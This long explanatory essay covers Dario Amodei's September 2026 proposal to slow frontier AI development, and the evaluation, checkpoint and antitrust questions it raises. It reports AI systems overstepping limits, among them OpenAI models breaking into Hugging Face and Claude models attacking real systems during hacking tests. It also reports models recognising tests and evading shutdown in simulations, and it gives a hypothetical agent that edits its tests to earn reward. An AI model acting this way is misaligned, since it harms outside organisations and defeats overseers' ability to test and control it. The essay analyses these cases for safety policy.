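# Dario Amodei's September 2026 Case for Slowing Frontier AI

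## How the September 2026 essay came about

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his personal website on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under what he called "pacing", companies would keep training new models but would take long enough over each advance to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His three-step plan began with a commitment from Anthropic alone and ended with talks between governments.

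Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start the company in 2021, and they have presented it as the more careful of the two. By September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a call to slow down had large financial stakes. The call also fit poorly with what Amodei had written eight months earlier, that substantially slowing AI was not realistic. Puel (2026) treated the new essay as a reversal in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a commentary that accompanied the French translation.

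### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model in September 2026, counted as a frontier model then but will lose that status to its successors.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon gives a list, but an agent that is also given a card number may compare the fares, book a seat and put the trip in the calendar. Agents can also communicate and act together in large groups, which researchers call swarms.

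Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and knowing that it does. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the system hides the complaints form. The number falls, but this is a small alignment failure. The definition includes "knowing" because the shop may not discover the failure for some time.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, evaluators might give a model a program with a security hole and see whether it can break in. This is like a driving test, in which the examiner learns more about whether the candidate can park than about how they will drive alone.

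Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The concern is that each generation might build the next one faster than people could build or check it. The process had visibly begun by mid-2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to research Anthropic published in June, Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's codebase.

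### January: slowing down is "untenable"

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a roughly 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Slowing down was not among the main remedies, and near the end Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

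Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it emerged almost on its own from enough data and computing power. If one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the economic and military prize was so large and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

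The argument depends mostly on that last step. He accepted that a law or an agreement could in principle restrain rival companies within one country, but he had no comparable answer for rival states, so the most he would offer was "a slight moderation". Under his proposal, democracies would deny autocracies the chips that powerful AI requires and the machines for making them. That would put the autocracies a few years behind, and the democracies could use some of that lead to build more carefully. He thought even this would be politically difficult, because policymakers in Washington had largely rejected the export controls and modest regulation it depended on.

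Amodei also favored restraint because he wanted more evidence. In January he wanted only "limited rules" while people learned whether stronger ones were justified. He thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but first he wanted stronger signs of imminent, concrete danger and enough understanding of that danger to write rules that would address it.

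Separating these two objections helps in judging how far he later changed his mind. Bad enough events that summer could supply the missing evidence, but they could not, by themselves, give anyone a way to hold an authoritarian government to an agreement.

### June: test the models, and block the dangerous ones

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much frontier models could threaten cybersecurity, with possible disruption to the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not long after that.

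Until then Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, including ones in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. Amodei now wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to run capability evaluations and other tests on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. He wanted that power limited to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism, and he left open whether a public agency or government-licensed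 private firms should do the testing.

This went much further than "limited rules", but it was still not a proposal to slow down. The government could have vetoed a model's deployment, but it could not have limited how quickly a company built its next model or what the company ran on its own machines in the meantime. That distinction soon had some practical importance. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Nolan reported that one of them was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

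Amodei's position on rival states had not changed much either. The June essay describes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei said that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he advised against adopting such measures before the danger warranted them.

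### July: a request for brakes

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They concluded that society might need "the option to buy time", and asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

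So the signatories were asking for a way to slow AI development, and left for later the question of when to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the statement and stressed this point. Some of the coverage blurred it. The CBS News headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, goes beyond what the signatories had jointly written.

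Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them under their own names. The full list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Mowshowitz quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories included many of the most senior researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI added that it expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future".

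The signatories disagreed on how soon that would be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, and signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Critics outside the companies thought the wording too soft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine something much milder than many signatories feared.

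Given this range of views, Amodei's signature cannot show that he already wanted to slow down in July. It does show some movement on the harder of his January objections, the lack of an enforcement mechanism. He had treated that as a reason to give up on the idea, but in July he signed a request that governments start building the tools such a mechanism would need.

### The week before publication

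On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also signed the July statement, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our ...". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and were not saying so as a marketing stunt. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated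 Press report. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon's testimony was narrower than its reception might suggest, and was evidence of competitive pressure more than of any particular breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had split his three years of research between OpenAI and Anthropic, and had spent only four months at Anthropic. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about where the incentives led: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described models that recognise when someone is testing them as "a daily fact" of the work, which is a problem for anyone relying on evaluations, because such models may behave well only when tested. He had a decent answer to the suspicion that AI companies talk up danger to make their products look powerful, since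 he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's remark is arguably more telling than Coxon's, because Hubinger was staying at Anthropic and was partly responsible for writing the plan.

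Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic's safety team also became news that week, though he had left about two weeks earlier. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his decision on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agreed that the companies were on course to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. He blamed competition, which in his view pushes them all to underinvest in safety, and he attributed partly to luck the fact that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

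Benton was more specific than Coxon about what to do. He wrote that just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, and he was optimistic that people could build the technical tools to do it. But he thought political will was missing, as was legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to restrain themselves. He doubted that the political will would appear while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the companies, so he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. A day later, Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wanted inside every frontier company.

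Amodei wrote that his view had changed "over the last few months" because of the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration of AI progress since roughly the summer. Shortly before the essay appeared, Anthropic had also said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted, as Fortune noted. The resignations may have affected when he published the essay, but his account suggests that he began to change his mind before they happened.

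There was also a sign that week that Anthropic might not have to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed on 11 September by The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). His remark did not commit OpenAI to slowing down, but it bore on one step of the January argument, that if one company held back, the others would build the same thing nearly as fast. It did not address the step about rival states. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was already warning that a slowdown could hand China the advantage, and Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington within weeks.

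## What Amodei said was falling behind, and why he wanted to slow down

Amodei named two concerns that had convinced him of the need to slow down, faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident, and went on to explain what companies could do with extra time. Put together, his reasons form a fairly simple argument:

1. AI increasingly builds AI. This is the main reason it has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, and unchecked it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
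2. Agents have already acted against their developers' intent, most seriously in the Hugging Face incident and less severely at other companies, including Anthropic.
3. Agents that were more capable and just as misaligned could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6–12 months.
4. Safety researchers can now make good use of extra time, because current models are advanced enough to learn from.
5. Companies should therefore improve capabilities more slowly, so that the work of preventing harm can keep up.

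Someone could accept everything here about the danger and still reject the case for a slowdown. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a policy essay from the same summer, Fist and Khan asked both how seriously to take self-improving AI and whether it justifies slowing down. If extra time would not make AI any safer, the danger might be a reason to stop building it, but hardly a reason to build it more slowly. The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that researchers can now use the time. It also assumes that safety work can continue at full speed while capabilities slow down, which is less obvious than it sounds.

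The claim that agents already act against their developers' intent is the easiest to check, and the evidence is not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

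The testers had deliberately left the internet connected. They were also running the model without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general releases, so nine in 43 shouldn't be read as the rate at which the public version of Claude misbehaves. But Amodei's argument depends only on models sometimes overstepping when they are able to and nothing blocks them, which AISI observed.

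### What he would do with the time

The day after he published the essay, Amodei told CBS that safeguards, understanding and control had to keep up with the technology, according to 龙's Chinese report of the interview, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. He described AI progress as a series, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and said the curve was now starting to steepen. He admitted that even he had not really grasped how progress this fast would feel.

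In the essay, Amodei named four kinds of work that would benefit from a slower pace. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, listed them as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Operational excellence mostly means running AI systems securely, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

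### Control and alignment methods

Alignment concerns an AI system's aims, and control means limiting the damage if those aims are wrong, for example by monitoring the system, restricting its access or shutting it down. Amodei feared that recursive self-improvement could leave developers unable to understand or control their systems, and wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

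Amodei did not think an off switch would be enough. According to 龙, when CBS raised a bill that would require one, he replied that a sufficiently powerful model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that this had already happened in simulations. He preferred to layer several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each would cover gaps in the others.

The essay also links to a more specific diagnosis, which Anthropic published on 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's incidents with the company's own models to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a conclusion that suits what it is already trying to do. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

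Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, but its models still had them. This is probably the clearest case of alignment methods falling behind in the sense Amodei meant, since researchers could detect a fault well before they could train it out.

Amodei would spend some of the extra time training models to behave better and some on interpretability, which he likened to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. A reliable scan could in principle distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well only when tested. Later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends on careful training, the ability to see inside it, and developers' readiness to hold it back.

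He was less clear about how this work would succeed. As Ball summarizes it, the alignment item amounts to training models to behave, which is more the field's goal than a method for reaching it. Ball also mentions no estimate of how long interpretability researchers need before they can rely on their scans. Without one, it is hard to say how large the lag is or how much companies would have to slow down.

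### Evaluations

Amodei worried that testing gets harder as models improve. More capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems, so a test that worked on last year's model may miss the same fault in this year's. Evaluators who don't improve their tests can therefore fall behind. He proposed using the time gained from a slowdown to build a wider range of tests, and bringing in embedded evaluators.

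Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some support to this worry. It lists limitations of the company's misalignment assessment. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Some kinds of misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than expected. The report also allows that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If a dangerous ability appears in one jump, lowering the average speed of development helps only if evaluators test often enough to catch it.

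Amodei also conceded in the essay that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside checks at the time were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's reasoning. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they could not examine anything the report left out.

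In the CBS interview, Amodei suggested that evaluators might help set the speed of AI development. He had compared them to food inspectors, and the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with a technology that changes this fast. He answered that they could say what pace they were able to follow, and that this could become one factor in limiting the technology's pace, as 龙 reported. The idea is sensible because it ties the speed of development to something people can observe. It would also make the limit depend on how many inspectors there are and how much access they have, so a company could speed up by paying for more inspection. Amodei might well regard that as a good incentive.

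Some safety work is ahead of schedule. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. The success was narrow, because the system looks for holes in the filters that stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, and cannot show whether Claude itself is aligned. But it suggests that safety work can also speed up where researchers can automate it and measure the result.

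### Security

Amodei's "operational excellence" covers monitoring models, sandboxing them (running them in an environment sealed off from real systems), keeping training environments clean and fixing problems in the data. These measures are mostly defences against a company's own AI systems.

Anthropic's record that year shows why he thought they needed work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

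Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth, an intrusion in January 2026, went unnoticed for about seven months, until August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found nothing else as serious.

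Security is the weakest part of the case for slowing down, because checking whether a test machine is online doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. A company could hire more people to do this and keep developing models at the same speed. By the end of August, Anthropic was already reporting improvements to its containment and monitoring. Amodei thought a slower pace was necessary, "not just investing in risk prevention". His argument is more convincing for alignment, where researchers don't yet know what would work, though slowing down could also help security because people in a hurry make more configuration errors.

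How much time readers think Anthropic needs may well depend on which of these problems they think matters most. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that if the world mainly needs operational excellence and companies that care about safety, Anthropic has some operations to fix but could probably manage it. If the problems go well beyond that, he thought, the outlook is grim for everyone.

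Ball's summary of the four areas does not mention theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Anthropic's August risk report does include the security of weights among the company's safeguards. But theft matters for pacing in particular, because if a company holds back its best model for a year and someone steals it in the first month, the thief can keep developing it and the delay adds much less safety than planned.

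Ball complained that none of the four areas would produce anything for the public to read, which she called "pacing without publishing". That overstates the secrecy, since Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its incidents. Her narrower point is that such findings rarely appear in the documentation people consult before deciding whether to trust a model. This matters because Amodei also wanted the extra time for public deliberation about how society uses AI, and people can't deliberate about risks they haven't heard of.

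### Why not in 2023?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei wrote that the idea had made little sense at the time because there was no good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

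In January, Amodei had made a different complaint, that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The two complaints are consistent, because a pause in 2023 would have responded to a danger that nobody had yet observed, and researchers would have spent it studying models that did not show the behaviour in question.

This argument is stronger for alignment research than for pausing in general, because much of what Amodei proposed in September does not depend on having advanced models to study. Evaluators have to negotiate access to companies, lawmakers have to decide when competitors may cooperate, and governments have to work out how to check on each other. People could have started on all of this in 2023, and the three extra years would have been useful by 2026.

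Anthropic seemed to recognise this second use of time in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option of slowing down so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. The blogger who quoted that line in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) found it hard to take seriously because, he wrote, the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that now looks quaint. An early false alarm is a fair reason to ask for specifics, but by September Amodei could point to actual computer intrusions, which nobody could have done with GPT-2.

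### "An extra year or two"

Amodei believed that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not give a probability for that risk, with or without the extra time. His view is perhaps best read as the judgement of someone who sees a lot of unpublished research and also runs an AI company.

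Slowing down would also delay medical advances, and Amodei is more aware of this than most people who want to slow down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he told CBS that it was hepatitis C. If he is right about AI's potential, delaying those cures by a year or two would mean many more deaths. His argument holds only if the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths, which is plausible if the risk includes a catastrophe on the scale he describes, but he did not compare the two.

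Some critics think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He did not believe that researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up their work. The two estimates don't quite contradict each other, because "greatly reduce" is a lower bar than "very small". A cut from 20% to 5%, for example, would greatly reduce the risk without making it very small.

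As a hypothetical example, suppose that a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the safety work needed to handle it will take 24. At full speed, the capability arrives when the safety work is half done. If companies halve the pace of AI development, the capability arrives in month 24, just as the safety work finishes. The slowdown adds one year, the low end of Amodei's range.

If the safety work takes ten years, as someone with Lifland's views might suppose, companies would have to cut their pace to a tenth. Nobody knows either number. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop the car. The comparison works if the driver can learn nothing on the way, but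 Amodei's whole case is that researchers can reduce the uncertainty somewhat while development continues slowly. Still, Häggström is right that companies can't be sure any particular pace is slow enough if they don't know where the danger begins.

The example also assumes that safety researchers work just as fast when capabilities slow down. They may not, if they need more capable models to study or to help with the research. In the extreme case, safety work advances only when capabilities do, and no slowdown would help. Halving the pace of capabilities would also halve the pace of safety work, so the dangerous capability would arrive a year later with the safety work still half done.

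A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose that researchers can do the first 12 months of safety work on today's models, but need models three-quarters of the way to the dangerous capability for the other 12. At half speed, those models arrive in month 18. The researchers finish the first part in month 12, wait six months for the models, and complete only half of the second part before the dangerous capability arrives in month 24. To give them enough time by slowing everything evenly, companies would have to cut the pace to a quarter of full speed, and the dangerous capability would take four years to arrive.

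It would be much quicker to delay development once the more useful models exist. Companies could develop at full speed for nine months to reach those models, hold capabilities there for a year, and then resume. The dangerous capability would again arrive in month 24, but with the safety work finished. So if safety research depends on stronger models, the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length.

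The obvious trouble with this schedule is that companies would have to hurry towards the danger and then trust themselves to stop. The pseudonymous writer CA23 thinks Anthropic is already following a version of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) described the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then using its lead to pause and work on alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month. If that estimate is anywhere near right, no company's own lead would give it the year that the invented schedule needs, so its competitors would have to hold back as well.

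Amodei's comparison with bacteria makes the problem harder to dismiss, because in making it he concedes that alignment research can depend on how capable the models are. If the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, the same might be true of the models of 2026 and those of 2028. His argument holds only if current models are capable enough that this is no longer a serious obstacle.

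There is some evidence that at least some problems persist long enough for researchers to study them in one model and use what they learn on another. Anthropic blamed its incidents on motivated reasoning and the narrow pursuit of tasks, faults it had already described in earlier system cards. Researchers could start on those now. But the company also warned that tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and an extra year spent on today's models would help much less with problems that first appear in more powerful ones.

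## The three steps Amodei proposed

If Anthropic slowed down by itself, its competitors could use the time to overtake it. Amodei's plan therefore had to reach other companies and eventually other countries. In the September essay, Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company takes in a team of outside evaluators and gives them ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
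3. The US and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Amodei added that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, so governments could start negotiating before the companies agreed on anything.

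Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under the plan, companies would only have to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models. He also opposed a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. He reportedly told CBS that a complete ban would mean never getting AI's medical breakthroughs.

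"Adequate time" is a condition for companies to meet, and it is hard to tell how much it would slow them down. A company that finished its safety work early could in principle meet the condition without slowing down at all. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which followed the employees' July statement by about a week, defines pacing more measurably, as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition refers to a date, but nobody can observe when the same capability would otherwise have arrived.

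### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR. According to 龙, Amodei said in the CBS interview that they might one day come from a government agency instead. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess alignment.

That assessment would cover the training process as well as the finished model. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. The agent discovers that it can edit the tests. An evaluator who sees only the finished agent might try it for weeks on tasks where the tests are locked and find nothing wrong, but with the training records, they could see how often the agent had edited a test and earned a reward for it.

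Anthropic offered the evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish. The desks and badges are useful because someone who sits near the engineers can ask about a strange result before anyone has written it up. The right to publish addresses a weakness of METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, since Anthropic could have vetoed that review. Amodei wrote that by the end of November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

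Amodei's precedent was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, and nothing in their list of tasks would let them stop a training run or block a release. They could report a serious problem, but the company would still decide what to do.

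The wording of the step also doesn't specify who would receive the incident reports. Telling a company's board about a near miss is quite different from telling a regulator or the public. It also doesn't specify who would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that did both could replace a team it found too strict.

Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". That is a fair description, but evaluators can only verify commitments that a company has made, and Anthropic had promised to let outsiders watch without promising to slow down by any particular amount. Puel called Anthropic's measures modest, but noted that no AI laboratory had previously committed to unilateral measures.

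Sam Altman soon wrote that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with similar access, according to 阿波罗新闻网's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026), a Chinese-language report that quotes Amodei's essay at length. Two companies had now promised access, but neither had promised to slow down by a specific amount.

### Agreement among companies in democracies

Amodei wanted regulation to slow the companies down. He thought it would be the most effective way to pace AI because it would cover every US frontier company, including any that refused to cooperate voluntarily. In the passages that 阿波罗新闻网 quotes, he wanted all the frontier companies to work with the government to formalize the use of embedded evaluators and implement rules that balance AI's capabilities with its safety.

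Such rules could apply at an earlier stage than the power to block deployment that Amodei proposed in June, because they could also cover how quickly a company develops a model.

Because legislation is slow and AI was moving quickly, Amodei wanted the companies to start agreeing on voluntary standards alongside the push for regulation. He expected embedded evaluators to make this easier. Two companies might each be willing to wait three months before training a more powerful model if the other waited too. But each would know that the other could announce a pause and keep training in private, so neither would have much reason to wait. Evaluators inside both companies could confirm to each that the other had stopped, without revealing its trade secrets.

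An agreement like this might break competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to give their customers less. A joint promise to delay better models resembles such an agreement, even if the motive is safety. Amodei proposed that the US government issue limited antitrust waivers for certain kinds of safety discussion. Officials could mediate the talks or permit them without taking part. He also suggested that an industry body with some connection to the government could host them, and mentioned a mechanism proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

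He seemed to want more from the government when he spoke to CBS the next day. According to 龙, he said that the companies would need to set safety standards for releasing models, and perhaps for the pace of releases, and that the government had to be present for those talks. The two positions are compatible if a waiver gets the talks started and officials join before the companies agree on anything. But the government would have much less influence over the result if it only granted permission than if it took part.

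The companies would agree to "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress," where "unchecked" could mean either unrestrained or unexamined. If it means unexamined, companies could move as fast as they liked between examinations. Amodei offered checkpoints as one possible scheme, and they work roughly this way. A checkpoint is a point in development that a model with a given dangerous capability may pass only with certified evidence of its alignment.

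### One model at a checkpoint

Suppose a company is developing a model called Heron, and the frontier companies have agreed on a checkpoint for models that can break into computer networks without human help. The model, numbers and procedure are invented.

The process starts with a capability test. Evaluators give Heron ten practice networks to break into. The companies have agreed that a model reaches the checkpoint if it breaks into five, and Heron breaks into seven. If it had broken into only three, the company could have continued without showing that Heron was aligned.

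Someone has to choose the capability, the test and the threshold, because the idea of a checkpoint does not specify them. With a threshold of eight, Heron would not have been stopped. The evaluators also need to see the best Heron can do. Models can sometimes recognise tests, and a model that deliberately did badly would never reach the checkpoint. The company might not try very hard to correct the low score.

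Next, the company has to produce evidence that Heron will not use its hacking ability against its developers' wishes. It might submit training records, interpretability results and many trials in which Heron had the chance to leave an exercise and attack a real system. If the company ran 2,000 such trials and Heron behaved properly in every one, a standard statistical rule of thumb would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%.

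Whether that is good enough depends on how people will use Heron. A failure rate of 0.15% would probably produce no failures in a hundred tasks, but it would produce 1,500 a day if people gave Heron a million tasks a day. The calculation is also valid only if Heron behaves the same way in trials as it does elsewhere, which is the hardest thing for evaluators to establish. A workable checkpoint would need a standard of evidence that takes all this into account, and researchers don't yet have one they can rely on.

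Someone then has to certify the evidence. The embedded evaluators are natural candidates because they already have access to the company. But certifying it would give them a new power to delay a product on which the company had spent billions of dollars, so the company would care a great deal about who they were. A public agency or a government-licensed firm could certify the evidence instead. Amodei had considered both for the mandatory tests he proposed in June.

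In the last stage, Heron moves to its next step if the evidence passes and waits if it fails. Depending on where the companies have put the checkpoint, that step is further training, use inside the company, or public release. A checkpoint only before release would leave a large gap, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a checkpoint before release would not have applied to it. The companies would also have to agree on whether Heron may be retrained and retested, and on what their own models may do in the meantime.

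Checkpoints have an advantage over a fixed delay because the length of the wait depends on the safety work. A company that aligns its models quickly loses little time, while one that neglects alignment can't proceed. The wait also comes when the models are already fairly capable, which is useful if researchers need capable models to study.

The disadvantage is that nobody can say beforehand how long a model would have to wait. If researchers could not produce convincing evidence about Heron, it would wait indefinitely. For models with that capability, pacing would amount to the halt that Amodei said he did not want. Perhaps he would accept that in a particular case, since the alternative is to let a dangerous model through because the deadline has passed.

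### How much slowing the US lead allows

Amodei proposed that companies in democracies slow down by no more than the US lead over authoritarian states, mainly China. If they slowed any more, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them and create a serious national security risk. Those projects might fail to align their models. Even if they succeeded, they could be able to dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a critical Chinese commentary, singled out this condition.

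The US lead therefore limits how much extra time a slowdown can provide for safety work. President Trump put the lead at about a year that week. As an illustration, suppose it is 12 months and developers in both countries normally make one month of progress each month. If the US companies halve their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 24 months. In that time they make 12 months of progress, so the slowdown gives them 12 extra months for safety work.

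A gentler slowdown gains the same amount of time. At three-quarters of full speed, the lead lasts 48 months and the companies make 36 months of progress in that time, so they again gain 12 months. This is the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for, but it uses up the entire lead, and he wanted to preserve as much of the lead as possible.

He also proposed making the budget larger. He asked the US to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and catches up for much less than independent development would cost. He also wanted AI companies to protect their models'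 weights better against theft.

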